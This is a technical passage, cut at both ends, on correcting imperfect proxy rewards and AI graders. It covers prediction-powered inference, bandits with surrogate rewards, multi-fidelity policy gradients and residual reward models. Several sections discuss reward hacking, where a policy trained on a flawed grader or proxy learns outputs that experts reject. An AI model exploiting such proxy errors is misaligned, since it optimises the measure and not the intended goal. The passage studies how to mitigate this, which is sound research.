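Sometimes the labels come from a different distribution altogether, such as last month's version of the chatbot. The remedy is to multiply each labelled error by an importance weight,

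w = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

which is how much more likely the new policy is to give that response. This works if the same response would earn the same true reward under both policies, and if the old policy sometimes gave every response that the new one can give. When developers can't compute the ratio, they can estimate it. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) weights each labelled case by the odds that a case with its features would be unlabelled.

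Suppose the old policy gave long answers 5% of the time and the new one gives them 60% of the time. Long answers then get a weight of 12 and short ones a weight of 0.42. A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted labels a weighted sample is worth is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Of 200 labels from the old policy, about ten would be on long answers, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 27. If the old policy gave long answers only 0.1% of the time, each would have a weight of 600, and there would be an 82% chance that none of the 200 labels was on a long answer. In that case, the estimate would contain no information about long answers, which the new policy mostly gives, and nothing in the labelled data would reveal the problem. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because the rare samples that do include a long answer have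 very large errors that offset the others on average.

The weights grow quickly for text. If a new policy makes each token (a word or part of a word) of a 500-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 145 times as likely. Preference data add another multiplication. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies a difference correction to a preference-training loss and uses the product of the ratios for both responses in a pair. Capping the weights makes the estimate less noisy but brings back some bias.

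### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

These formulas are much older than AI graders. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the difference estimator to a 1976 paper on surveys by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. A survey statistician may have a few facts from a census or official records about everyone in a population, but can interview only a sample. A model predicts everyone's answers from those facts, and the interviews correct the predictions. The version with a tuned λ corresponds to another survey method, the generalised regression estimator. The approach is still used in official statistics. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) starts from the same formula and notes that poor predictions make the estimate noisier but not biased.

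Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They treat the predictor as a black box and correct for its errors when estimating medians and regression coefficients as well as averages. Mozer argues that machine-learning researchers have not fully credited survey sampling, although Angelopoulos and colleagues do identify their estimator of a mean as the difference estimator.

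The 2023 paper tested the method on real data that already had true labels, and counted how many labels it took to establish a finding at the 95% level. Answering a question about protein structure took 316 labels with predictions from AlphaFold, a protein-folding model, and 799 without them. Answering a question about the share of spiral galaxies took 189 instead of 449. The reduction was much smaller for gene expression, from 900 to 764. In every application, treating the predictions as true measurements gave a confidence interval that excluded the right answer.

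Researchers have since used the method to evaluate AI systems and to supplement opinion surveys. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) combines automatic quality scores with a few human ratings, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) combines AI predictions of people's answers with real ones. According to the second paper, a predictor that is only modestly accurate about individuals can still help estimate an average, as long as predictions are cheap and real answers are expensive.

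### Using the corrected average to make decisions

So far we have used the labels only for measurement, but in a multi-armed bandit problem, a program must also act on its estimates. It repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, and each choice earns a random reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best arm every time. A standard strategy, upper confidence bound (UCB), chooses the arm with the highest plausible average reward, which is the estimated average plus a margin for uncertainty. Rarely tried arms have wide margins, which makes the program more likely to try them again.

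Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, add a proxy to this strategy. Their algorithm, MLA-UCB, starts with a pool of proxy rewards for each arm. It tries every arm four times and observes both the true and the proxy reward each time. From then on, it estimates each arm's average true reward with the tuned control variate, using that arm's own λ and its own pool. It adds a margin that, once there are enough data, is roughly proportional to

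σ · √((1 − ρ²)/n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the arm. It then chooses the arm with the highest total, observes the two rewards and updates its estimates. An earlier bandit algorithm also used control variates, but it required their exact averages, which in practice would take an unlimited supply of proxy scores.

A narrower margin reduces regret because the program tries an inferior arm only until its margin is small compared with its gap Δ, the amount by which its average falls short of the best arm's. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, shows that this reasoning covers a whole family of such algorithms. For MLA-UCB, the main term of the regret after T rounds is

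sum over inferior arms of 2Δ · log T / log(1 + Δ²/(σ²(1 − ρ²)))

Setting ρ to 0 gives the best possible result without a proxy. With a gap of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.49 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 450 tries of an inferior arm without a proxy and about 170 with a proxy with a correlation of 0.8. Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that performs reasonably on every problem of this kind can improve on the main term.

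The proxy does not have to rank the arms correctly. In one simulation, it gave the best arm the lowest average, and MLA-UCB still had less regret than ordinary UCB. In another test, the task was to find the most accurate of three commercial language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on exam questions. The proxy was whether a free model, Llama 3.1 70B, got the same questions right. This proxy is identical for all three arms, so it cannot show which is best, but it shows whether an arm happened to get easy questions. The average ρ² was 0.15, and regret fell roughly in proportion.

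The regret result relies on three assumptions. The true and proxy rewards must jointly follow a normal distribution, every true reward must come with a proxy reward, and the proxy rewards in the pool must have the same distribution as those that arrive later. The last assumption could easily fail if the pool contains old users or old questions. Ji and colleagues drop the normality assumption in a version that applies each choice to a batch of cases, but their proof then requires batches of more than 18,000 cases for 1,000 rounds. The method still gave an improvement in their simulations with batches of about 100, so it seems to work well outside the conditions of the proof.

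### A correct average with wrong individual scores

Suppose experts approve of answers 1 to 60 out of 100, and a grader approves of answers 41 to 100. Both averages are 0.60, so the difference estimator makes no correction, yet the grader is wrong about 80 of the 100 answers. A policy trained on its scores would learn to give the answers that experts reject.

For the same reason, a corrected average does not by itself give a better reward for training. In the opening example, developers could subtract 0.116 from every grader score to bring the average to the estimated 0.584, but training would produce the same policy, as with the shifted proxy in the previous section. This is also true with a KL penalty, because subtracting a constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Multiplying every score by a positive λ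 doesn't change their order either, and under a KL penalty it is equivalent to changing β.

To correct the proxy for training, researchers need to know which responses it overrates relative to others. Mozer analyzes the equivalent problem for experiments that compare two groups. If researchers apply one pooled correction to both groups, it cancels in the comparison, leaving a bias equal to the difference between the proxy's average errors in the two groups. In the earlier example, the grader overrates long answers by 0.225 more than short ones. Subtracting 0.12 from every score doesn't change that gap, and collecting more expert labels would only make the estimate of 0.12 more precise.

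Mozer's solution is to correct each group separately, as MLA-UCB does for each arm. This works when there are few groups. With 100 labels on long answers and 100 on short ones, and errors with a standard deviation of about 0.31 in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two corrections would be about 0.044, small enough to detect a gap of 0.225. But ten yes-or-no features of an answer define 1,024 groups, more than five times the 200 labels. MLA-UCB also needs to try each arm four times to start, and a chatbot has far too many possible responses to try each one even once.

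Liu and colleagues instead apply the control variate to the policy gradient, using simulated and real robot data. The gradient is also an average, but it multiplies each reward by the parameter direction that makes the corresponding response more likely, so errors that cancel in the average reward can still affect the gradient.

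## Reinforcement learning across simulators of different accuracy

Robotics researchers often have several simulators of the same task. A crude one may ignore air resistance and run thousands of copies of a robot at once, while a more accurate one runs far more slowly. The physical robot is the most accurate source of data and usually the most expensive. Researchers have to decide which source to sample at each stage of training and how to combine the data when updating the policy. The best-known method for choosing a simulator requires the simulator's values to be close to the real ones, while methods that use a simulator to reduce noise require only that the two be correlated.

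### Moving up and down a chain of simulators

In *Reinforcement learning with multi-fidelity simulators*, Cutler, Walsh and How (2014) arrange simulators in a chain from least to most accurate, ending with the real world. The agent collects data at the least accurate level it can still learn from.

The method uses state-action values. Q(s, a) is the return that the agent would earn by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It also needs a learning algorithm that tracks where its own predictions are reliable, from a family called "Knows What It Knows". A state-action pair counts as known once the agent has enough data to predict what follows from it. Training then goes like this:

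1. The agent learns in the cheapest simulator until it has taken a set number of steps in a row through known pairs only.
2. It moves up one level and takes its Q-values with it. They tell it how good each action could be at the new level.
3. At the new level, it tries an action only if that action could still turn out to be the best.
4. If it keeps reaching situations that it never explored in the cheaper simulator, it moves back down, learns about them there and returns with better Q-values.
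5. Training ends when the agent meets only known pairs at the top level.

Older transfer methods carried what the agent had learned from the simulator to the real world once, with no way back.

The savings come from a limit on how wrong the cheap simulator can be. Its optimal values must differ from those of the level above by no more than a number β, for every state and action. It follows that

Q_real(s, a) ≤ Q_simulator(s, a) + β

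Suppose a robot can take three routes, and β is 2:

| Route | Value in the simulator | Highest possible real value | Actual real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 9.5 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The robot tries route A first because it has the highest upper bound. Once it learns that A is worth 9.5, it can rule out B and C without a real attempt at either. If β were 5, the upper bounds would be 15, 12 and 9, so the robot would have to try B as well.

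Setting β too small is dangerous. If route B were really worth 12, the simulator would be wrong by 5, but a robot using a β of 2 would still rule B out and never collect the real data that could reveal the mistake.

Khairy and Balaprakash (2022), in *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, object that developers have to know β in advance and usually can't. β also has to cover the largest error anywhere in the task, so one badly simulated part makes it large everywhere. Relying on β also discards information that a different method could use. For example, the reversed proxy from earlier scores every response at 1 minus its true reward and has a largest error of 1. With β = 1, the upper bounds for its four responses are 2, 1.7, 1.4 and 1, so the agent would try all of them, starting with the worst.

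When the condition holds, there are proven limits on the number of samples the framework needs. Cutler and colleagues report that it found near-optimal policies with fewer real-world samples than earlier transfer methods or learning without simulators. They extended the work in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning via Multifidelity Simulators* (2015).

Later researchers kept the chain of simulators but changed how the agent judges what it knows. Suryan and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values for unvisited states and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. This suits large or continuous tasks, in which an agent rarely visits the same state twice. A successor by Ryou, Wang and Karaman (2026) applies multi-fidelity learning to planning fast quadrotor flights and also uses estimated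 uncertainty to decide when to change simulators.

### Noise reduction with a table of values

Khairy and Balaprakash replace the bound with a correlation. Their method keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair and estimates the average return that the current policy earns from there. The agent first completes an episode in the expensive environment. It then asks the cheap simulator what reward it would have given at each step for the same state and action, which produces a cheap return for the same episode. Separately, it runs many cheap episodes from the same starting pair. The estimate is

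average expensive return + α · (average return of the many cheap episodes − average cheap return on the replayed episodes)

where α plays the part of the previous section's λ. The best α again multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², with ρ now the correlation between the expensive and cheap returns.

With less noise, the agent picks the better action more often. Suppose two actions have true values that differ by 1, and the variance of each estimate is 0.5. Khairy and Balaprakash's theorem then guarantees at least a 50% chance that the better action gets the higher estimate. With a correlation of 0.8 for both actions, the guarantee rises to 74%.

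They describe the estimator as unbiased, but this requires the replayed episodes and the fresh cheap ones to have the same average cheap return. This condition holds if the two environments differ only in their rewards. If their state transitions also differ, the replayed episodes follow the expensive environment's transitions and the fresh ones follow the cheap simulator's, so the two averages can differ no matter how many episodes the agent collects.

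In their main test, Khairy and Balaprakash generated random tasks with 200 states and eight actions, and made a less accurate version of each by adding noise to the transitions and rewards. Over 10,000 episodes in the accurate environment and 36 random seeds, their agent learned better policies than one that used only the accurate environment. The advantage disappeared when the added noise was ten times as strong as the signal. They also tested the method on designing neural networks. The true reward was a network's accuracy after 200 passes through its training data, and the proxy reward was its accuracy after ten. The method helped there too, and helped more when both environments allowed the same designs.

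A table can't list every state of a robot arm with continuous joint angles, so later work applies the control variate directly to the policy gradient.

### Paired rollouts and the gradient estimate

Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradient Algorithms*, introduced a method known as MFPG. A revised version followed in 2026 under the title *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*. It builds on REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, which uses the returns of sampled episodes. A rollout is one run of the policy in an environment. Each update has four steps:

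1. Run the current policy in the expensive environment a few times, and record each initial state and the random numbers used to choose actions.
2. Run the same policy in the cheap simulator from the same initial states with the same random numbers.
3. Run the policy many more times in the cheap simulator, with new initial states and new random numbers.
4. Combine all three sets of rollouts into one gradient estimate, and update the policy.

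The shared random numbers make the paired rollouts similar. A policy for a robot typically outputs an average action and a spread, and the robot's action is

action = average + spread · noise

Suppose the shared noise at one step is 1.5 and the spread is 0.1. If the policy's average push is 0.40 in the more accurate simulator and 0.42 in the less accurate one, where the robot has moved slightly differently, the noise adds 0.15 to each, giving pushes of 0.55 and 0.57. With separate noise, one robot might push harder than usual while the other pushed more gently, and their returns would be less correlated.

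For each rollout of T steps, the algorithm computes

X = (1/T) · sum over steps of (G(t) − V(s)) · log π(a | s)

where V(s) is a value network's prediction of the return G(t). The gradient estimate is then

average over pairs of ∇[X_expensive + c · (X_cheap − μ_cheap)]

Here μ_cheap is the average X over the extra cheap rollouts, and c is the previous section's λ with the opposite sign.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed c. Sharing the initial state and the noise correlates the two members of a pair, but it doesn't change the distribution of rollouts from the less accurate simulator. X_cheap and μ_cheap therefore have the same expected value, and the term in round brackets averages to zero. In practice, the algorithm estimates c partly from the same rollouts, which can introduce a small bias.

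The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Liu and colleagues excluded Ant, a standard task with a four-legged robot, from their tests because its state includes contact forces that they couldn't reset reliably.

### What the convergence result guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that, as training continues, the gradient of the true objective shrinks to zero. The policy therefore approaches a point where no small change would improve it much, though that point may not be the best policy. After N updates with step sizes α_k, the smallest expected squared gradient so far is at most

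[J* − J₁ + (1 − ρ²) · (σ²L/2) · Σα_k²] / Σ(α_k − α_k²L/2)

where J₁ is the starting policy's average return in the expensive environment, J* is the best possible one, σ² limits the noise in the expensive gradient, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the policy changes. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Setting ρ to 0 gives the corresponding limit for training on expensive data alone.

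With a correlation of 0.8, the noise term falls to 36% of its original size, but the J* − J₁ term stays the same. The less accurate simulator therefore helps most when noise is the main obstacle.

The result compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that MFPG will be faster on a given task. The proof also applies the factor 1 − ρ² to the noise in the gradient, although ρ is the correlation between the single numbers X_expensive and X_cheap. A gradient has one component for each policy parameter, and reducing the noise in X need not reduce the noise in every component by the same factor.

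### Tests against methods that correct the cheap rewards

The experiments used the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The standard simulator served as the low-accuracy environment. The same simulator, with gravity or friction changed to between 0.5 and 5 times its normal value, served as the high-accuracy one. Each update could use only 100 steps of high-accuracy data and up to 100 times as much low-accuracy data. The main comparison covered 15 settings with 20 random seeds each.

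Liu and colleagues compared MFPG with two methods that correct the simulated reward. DARC trains two classifiers to tell whether data came from the expensive or the cheap environment. One sees a state, an action and the next state, and the other sees only the state and the action. The difference between their outputs estimates

log [P_expensive(next state | state, action) / P_cheap(next state | state, action)]

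DARC adds this number to the reward from the less accurate simulator. For instance, if a next state is ten times as likely in that simulator as in the more accurate environment, the robot's reward for reaching it falls by about 2.3. The policy then trains only on data from the less accurate simulator, using the corrected rewards.

PAR uses data from the more accurate simulator to learn to predict a compressed description of the next state. It then lowers the reward for each step in the less accurate simulator in proportion to the squared error of that prediction, and trains the policy on data from both simulators.

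Data from the less accurate simulator were usually harmless or helpful on Hopper with altered gravity and Walker2d with altered friction. MFPG significantly improved on training with only the more accurate simulator's data in all eight settings where gravity or friction changed by at most a factor of two, and no other method did so consistently. But DARC and PAR sometimes gained much more, because they let the policy learn directly from the less accurate simulator's data.

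HalfCheetah with altered friction was a harder test because data from the less accurate simulator tended to mislead the policy. When friction changed by up to a factor of two, DARC did significantly worse than training only on data from the more accurate simulator, while MFPG did about as well as that baseline. PAR did best, but it was very sensitive to the size of its penalty, which Liu and colleagues had to tune separately for each robot.

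They also counted collapses, meaning settings in which a method's median final return was less than half that of training on expensive data alone:

| Method | 15 main settings, 20 seeds each | 24 further settings, 5 seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| MFPG | 1 | 1 |
| PAR | 1 | 3 |
| DARC | 5 | 7 |
| Cheap data only | 5 | 8 |

The comparison may understate what DARC and PAR can do. Both were designed for soft actor-critic, but Liu and colleagues adapted them to REINFORCE so that every method used the same base algorithm.

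MFPG's advantage depended on the correlation. On Hopper, the correlation was high with gravity at 0.8 times its normal value and moderate at 2 times. At 5 times, it was close to zero, and MFPG performed about as well as training without the simulator. The advantage also shrank as the amount of high-fidelity data increased, and it had mostly disappeared above 500 high-fidelity steps per update.

It was hard to predict when training only in the standard simulator would be enough. On Hopper, a policy trained this way did relatively better when gravity doubled than when it halved. A developer who can't tell in advance whether such training will work has a good reason to accept MFPG's smaller but more reliable gains.

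### A simulator with the reward reversed

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the low-fidelity Hopper simulator the negative of the true reward. A policy trained only on this simulator learned to end each episode as quickly as possible instead of moving forward. A policy trained only on the scarce high-fidelity data made limited progress. MFPG did substantially better than either.

The control variate still removes noise here because the reversed returns are correlated with the true returns. If a rollout has an unusually low reversed return, the paired rollout in the more accurate simulator probably has an unusually high true return. This correlation is negative, so c changes sign. Pooling the two kinds of data would instead reward the robot for falling over.

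However, a reversed reward, like the reversed proxy, is an unusually easy kind of wrong reward. The test also needed a different safety rule. In the experiments with altered gravity and friction, the algorithm dropped the control variate whenever the estimated correlation was negative, because a negative value there was probably noise. That rule would have switched off the correction in the reversed-reward test, so developers need some idea of whether a negative correlation is plausible.

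### Why the move to PPO failed

Most modern robot training uses PPO. The 2025 paper included a version of MFPG that simply replaced REINFORCE with PPO. It did not consistently beat the REINFORCE version and sometimes did worse than PPO with high-fidelity data alone. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues explained the failure and published a repaired algorithm, MFPG-PPO.

One problem was that the pairs lost their correlation. REINFORCE compares whole episodes that start from the same state, whereas PPO collects short segments from many robots at once, and a segment may begin in the middle of an episode. By then, the robot in the more accurate simulator and its counterpart in the less accurate one may be in very different states, or one may have fallen while the other is still walking.

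The other problem was the coefficient c, which the algorithm must estimate from very few pairs. If X has the same variance in both environments, the control variate multiplies the variance by

1 + 2cρ + c²

With a correlation of 0.17, the best coefficient c is −0.17, which removes 2.9% of the variance. Setting c to −0.6 would increase the variance by about 16%. PPO also makes several small updates from each batch of data, and each update changes the policy, so a coefficient that was right at the start can soon be wrong.

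Directly replacing REINFORCE with PPO gave the lowest training returns in Liu and colleagues' comparison of designs, even with the new way of collecting data. In the versions that used the control variate without first checking it, it made the estimate noisier in most iterations, sometimes by a factor of more than 1,000.

### Resetting the cheap twin and checking the correction

To keep the paired trajectories similar, MFPG-PPO regularly resets the less accurate simulator to the target robot's current state. In tests with two simulators, it does this every 24 steps. For a physical arm, it divides each 60-step episode into three segments and starts each corresponding simulated segment from the arm's measured state. The paired trajectories still share their action noise, but they have less time to diverge.

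The algorithm re-estimates c for each small update. It uses the control variate only if the correlation differs from zero with 90% confidence and the corrected numbers vary less than the uncorrected ones. Otherwise it sets c to 0 and performs an ordinary PPO update using only data from the more accurate simulator. Removing either the repeated estimates or the checks did limited harm to learning, but removing both made it collapse at one of the two data budgets tested.

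The resets bring back bias because the paired segments from the less accurate simulator now start from states reached in the more accurate one, while the extra rollouts follow the states reached in the less accurate one. The two averages can therefore differ, in which case the correction doesn't average to zero. If the paired segments average 0.5, the extra rollouts average 0.3 and c is −0.6, the estimate of X is wrong by −0.12 on average. In the earlier experiments, similar resets sped up learning with friction at 1.2 times normal but hurt it at 0.5 times, so Liu and colleagues had left them out.

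Starting the extra simulated rollouts from the same states as the real episodes would remove this bias, but it would also make some of the noise impossible to remove. Suppose the four real episodes in an update happen to begin with the cube in easy positions. If every simulated rollout starts from those positions too, the simulated results can't reveal that they were easier than usual. Liu and colleagues prove that this part of the variance would remain even with a perfect simulator. They accepted some bias so that the correction could act on all of the noise.

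PPO is biased even when it uses only high-fidelity data, because it relies on a value network's predictions and limits the size of each update. The convergence result for REINFORCE therefore doesn't apply to MFPG-PPO, and the evidence for MFPG-PPO comes from experiments.

### Correlation per step and per episode

On the physical arm, the correlation between the robot and its simulated twin was about 0.17 when the researchers compared them step by step, and about 0.6 when they compared episode totals. The robot usually grasped the cube later than the twin did, so the same success appeared at different steps but still counted towards both totals.

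With the best coefficient and an exact cheap average, the two correlations imply very different savings:

| Comparison | Correlation | Variance that remains | What four real episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.17 | 97.1% | 4.1 episodes |
| Whole episodes | 0.6 | 64% | 6.3 episodes |

The researchers compared whole episodes for the arm, even though this left four pairs per update instead of 240. With so few pairs, the estimated correlation varies greatly by chance, so they combined estimates from the last four updates before deciding whether to trust the simulator. The check was strict enough that four consecutive estimates of 0.6 would fail, though four of 0.7 would pass. For the walking robots, step-by-step comparisons worked well because their feet hit the ground at similar times in both simulators.

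### Results on walking robots and a real arm

In the hardest simulated task, a humanoid robot, the Unitree H1, walked over rough ground. Standard training runs 4,096 copies of the robot at once. Liu and colleagues allowed between 8 and 512 copies in the accurate simulator and added 4,096 in one that needed less compute, with simpler body shapes and coarser time steps. With 32 accurate copies or fewer, ordinary PPO earned almost no reward. At each of the three smallest settings (8, 16 and 32 accurate copies), MFPG-PPO matched or exceeded the average return of PPO with 16 times as much data from the accurate simulator.

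MFPG-PPO was tested on two robots, two kinds of terrain and four amounts of data from the more accurate simulator. It beat PPO trained on that data alone in 14 of the 16 settings and was never clearly worse. PAR had the same record, but on the hardest task its average return fell at two of the three increases in that data. DARC and simple pooling were among the methods with the largest gains on the four-legged robot, whose less accurate simulator was already good enough to train on directly. On the humanoid, they did no better than PPO trained without data from the less accurate simulator, and sometimes did worse.

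The test on a physical Franka arm was smaller but more realistic. The arm had to pick up a cube and lift it to a fixed point. Its camera failed to track the cube in about 69% of steps, whereas the simulator always provided the cube's position. Training started from a policy that succeeded almost always in simulation but in only 40% of real attempts. Each update used four real episodes and 8,192 extra simulated rollouts.

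After 80 updates, MFPG-PPO succeeded in 91.7% of real attempts, compared with 55.0% for PPO trained on real data alone. Each method had only three training runs, with 20 test attempts per run, but the worst MFPG-PPO run (90%) still beat the best PPO run (70%). As the policies improved on the real arm, their success in simulation fell, as expected if they were adapting to the hardware.

### Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive data

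Liu and colleagues also tested a version that decides before each update how many rollouts to buy from each simulator. This connects noise reduction with Cutler and colleagues' problem of where to collect data. If an expensive rollout costs k times as much as a cheap one, the best number of cheap rollouts for each expensive one is

√(k · ρ² / (1 − ρ²))

or 1 if the formula gives less than 1. Each expensive rollout needs a cheap twin, so the algorithm always buys at least one. At exactly 1 there are no extra cheap rollouts, and the algorithm updates on the expensive data alone.

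The next table gives the resulting variance as a fraction of the variance the developers would get by spending the same money only on expensive rollouts.

| Correlation | Cheap rollouts per expensive one, k = 10 | Variance, k = 10 | Cheap rollouts per expensive one, k = 1,000 | Variance, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1 | 110% | 5.5 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 98% | 24 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 52% | 65 | 22% |

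A simulator that needs a tenth of the resources is barely worth using when the correlation is 0.6. At 0.17, it is slightly worse than no simulator, because developers still have to run the paired low-fidelity rollouts. The formula assumes that paired and extra low-fidelity rollouts have the same distribution. The resets prevent this, so the formula is only a guide for MFPG-PPO. In tests with walking robots, where Liu and colleagues assumed that high-fidelity data took 10 times the resources of low-fidelity data, MFPG-PPO still beat PPO on high-fidelity data alone in all 16 settings.

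### Why every update needs new expensive data

The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's behavior, so an unbiased estimate needs samples collected by running that policy in the accurate simulator. Samples from an earlier policy can be used to estimate that earlier policy's gradient. The less accurate simulator can reduce the variance of an estimate made from a few new samples from the accurate one, but it can't replace those samples, because its correction averages to zero.

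A few samples per update can still add up to a lot of data. Each training run on the Franka arm needed 320 real episodes, or a little over an hour of movement excluding resets. The humanoid trained for 8,000 updates. Even with only eight copies of the robot, this took about 1.5 million steps in the more accurate simulator, equivalent to eight and a half hours of continuous movement for a single physical robot.

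The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. Pairing is easier there because the proxy and the human rater can score the same response, so there are no separate trajectories to diverge. But a developer with 1,000 human scores and 500 updates would average only two scores per update, too few to estimate either the correlation or the coefficient from that update alone.

Developers could reuse old high-fidelity data with importance weights, but uneven weights would add back the noise that the low-fidelity simulator was meant to remove. PPO reuses data this way for only a few small updates and limits the effect of the weights. Liu and colleagues suggest going further by reweighting a stored set of high-fidelity data and using new low-fidelity rollouts to reduce the extra noise, but they have not tested the idea.

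## Learning a correction term on top of a proxy reward

Noise reduction needs new true labels for every policy update. Developers can keep using old labels if they learn a correction to the proxy instead, because a label stays valid when the policy changes. If one output was better than another last month, it still is. The policy then trains on

learned reward = proxy reward + correction

Training keeps the proxy fixed and adjusts only the correction, usually a neural network. The true labels are usually preferences between two trajectories (records of complete attempts at a task) or between two short clips from them. Training fits the correction to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the total learned reward of each trajectory or clip as its score.

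### When the correction is simpler than the reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) state in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that a correction may need less data than the full reward when the correction is simpler to describe. For example, if a driving reward has 20 weights and the designers got 19 of them right, the labels have to determine one number instead of 20. Similarly, the proxy from earlier gives 1.2 to the worst of four responses and is right about the other three, so the correction is −1.2 for that response and 0 for the rest. A single comparison between the worst response and the best reveals the mistake, while putting four responses in order without a proxy takes at least three comparisons.

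Learning a correction takes no fewer true-reward labels than learning the true reward directly if the proxy has irregular errors everywhere. If the proxy scores outputs at random, for example, the correction has to represent the whole true reward and also cancel the random scores.

The reversed proxy, which scores each response at 1 minus its true reward, lies between these cases. Its correction is twice the true reward minus 1, so a network that receives only the response has to learn a function as complicated as the true reward. The correction also equals 1 minus twice the proxy score, so a network that receives the proxy score as an input only has to learn a linear function of that score.

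### Residual reward models

In *Residual Reward Models*, the correction network does receive the proxy's value, along with the state s and the action a:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + c(s, a, r₀(s, a))

where r₀ is the proxy and c is the correction. The researchers start from the assumption that, before anyone has given a label, the true reward is normally distributed around the proxy. The most probable reward given the labels then minimises

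preference loss + a multiple of c²

so the correction should be no larger than the labels require. In practice, they replace the squared penalty with a hard limit. The network's last layer is a tanh function, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. This isn't equivalent. A squared penalty discourages every correction a little but allows a large one if enough labels call for it, whereas the hard limit has no effect on small corrections and rules out large ones completely.

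Policy and correction train together:

1. The robot acts in a simulator, and the program stores every step.
2. Every 5,000 steps, a labeller compares 50 pairs of clips, each 50 steps long.
3. The program retrains the correction on the preferences collected so far.
4. It recalculates the learned reward of every stored step and continues training the policy.

The last step allows new labels to change what the policy learns from old experience.

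The researchers tried three kinds of proxy reward. The first was a handwritten formula, such as the negative sum of the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal. The second was a reward function that GPT-5 wrote as code from a task description and the simulator's source code. They kept the best of five candidates and never revised it. The third was an imitation reward that a network learned from 50 demonstrations by comparing them with its own attempts.

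GPT-5's proxy reward for a walking robot included the right factors (speed, posture and height) but added them together, whereas the true reward multiplies posture by speed. A robot that stands still at the right height therefore receives about half of the maximum reward, and the correction has to offset this before the robot has much incentive to walk. Training was slower with this proxy than with a handwritten one that only rewarded an upright torso.

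### Results on simulated and real arms

The main experiments used eight tasks, with ten training runs each. Four were manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a door, two were walking tasks, and two were manipulation tasks repeated with camera images as input. The labeller was a program that compared clips by their true reward. The main baseline was PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from preferences. Residual models with all three kinds of proxy learned faster than PEBBLE overall, although no kind was best on every task. GPT-5's rewards did best on the manipulation tasks, and the imitation rewards did best on the image tasks, where their image encoder also gave the policy a head start.

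Neither the proxy reward nor the learned correction was enough alone. On two manipulation tasks, policies trained only on the proxies succeeded at most 60% of the time, while the residual models reached 100%, even when the proxy rewarded only moving the hand towards the object. On the image tasks, policies trained only on the proxies almost never succeeded, because the proxy formulas could not include the object's current position.

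An alternative to a residual model is to train a reward network on demonstrations and then fine-tune it on preferences. On the button task, this approach stalled at 20% success, while a residual model that used the same imitation reward as a fixed proxy reached 100%. The researchers attributed the failure to the change of training objective. When they switched from demonstrations to preferences after 400,000 steps, the network's gradient fell almost to zero and the reward stopped changing. A residual model avoids the switch because it never retrains the proxy. This explanation is plausible, but they measured the gradient on only one task, and a different fine-tuning procedure might have avoided the collapse.

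The proxy helped most when labels were scarce or wrong. On the button task, when the number of preference labels was cut from the standard 5,000 to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while residual models with handwritten or GPT-5 proxies stayed at 85% or more. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, a method that learned the reward from scratch succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 99% for a residual model built on the same method with a handwritten proxy. With 15% flipped, the two rates fell to 2% and 46%, so careful labelling is still necessary with a proxy.

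Five volunteers then gave 400 preferences on a window-opening task. The residual model again learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. The volunteers saw each clip's total reward as a guide for close cases, which developers could not provide in a real application. Even so, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total in comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy.

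In the last tests, the researchers trained policies in simulation, using preferences that a program derived from the true reward, and then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. The hardest task was to pick up a cube and carry it to a target. After 800,000 simulated steps, the residual model's policies succeeded in 95% of real attempts and PEBBLE's in none. The gap was much smaller on easier tasks, at 95% against 90% for pushing and 100% against 95% for reaching. These tests show that the policies work on real hardware, but not that the correction can learn from labels collected there.

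### How large an error a bounded correction can reverse

Suppose the proxy scores a bad step higher than a good one by d. A correction between −1 and 1 can at most lower the bad step by 1 and raise the good one by 1, so it can reverse their order only if d is less than 2. For two 50-step clips, the total gap must be less than 100, and a step that appears in both clips can't help close that gap because it gets the same correction in each.

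Getting the exact reward right is harder than ranking the responses correctly. The proxy that gives 1.2 to the worst response needs a correction of −1.2, which is out of range. But a correction of −1 lowers the score to 0.2, below the best response's 1, so the policy would still learn to give the best response.

For a reversed proxy, the correction has to overturn every ranking at once. If the proxy's scores span a range w, the best it can do is add 1 to the lowest score and subtract 1 from the highest. The two then differ by 2 − w in the right direction:

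| Range of the reversed proxy | Difference after the largest correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | True reward fully recovered |
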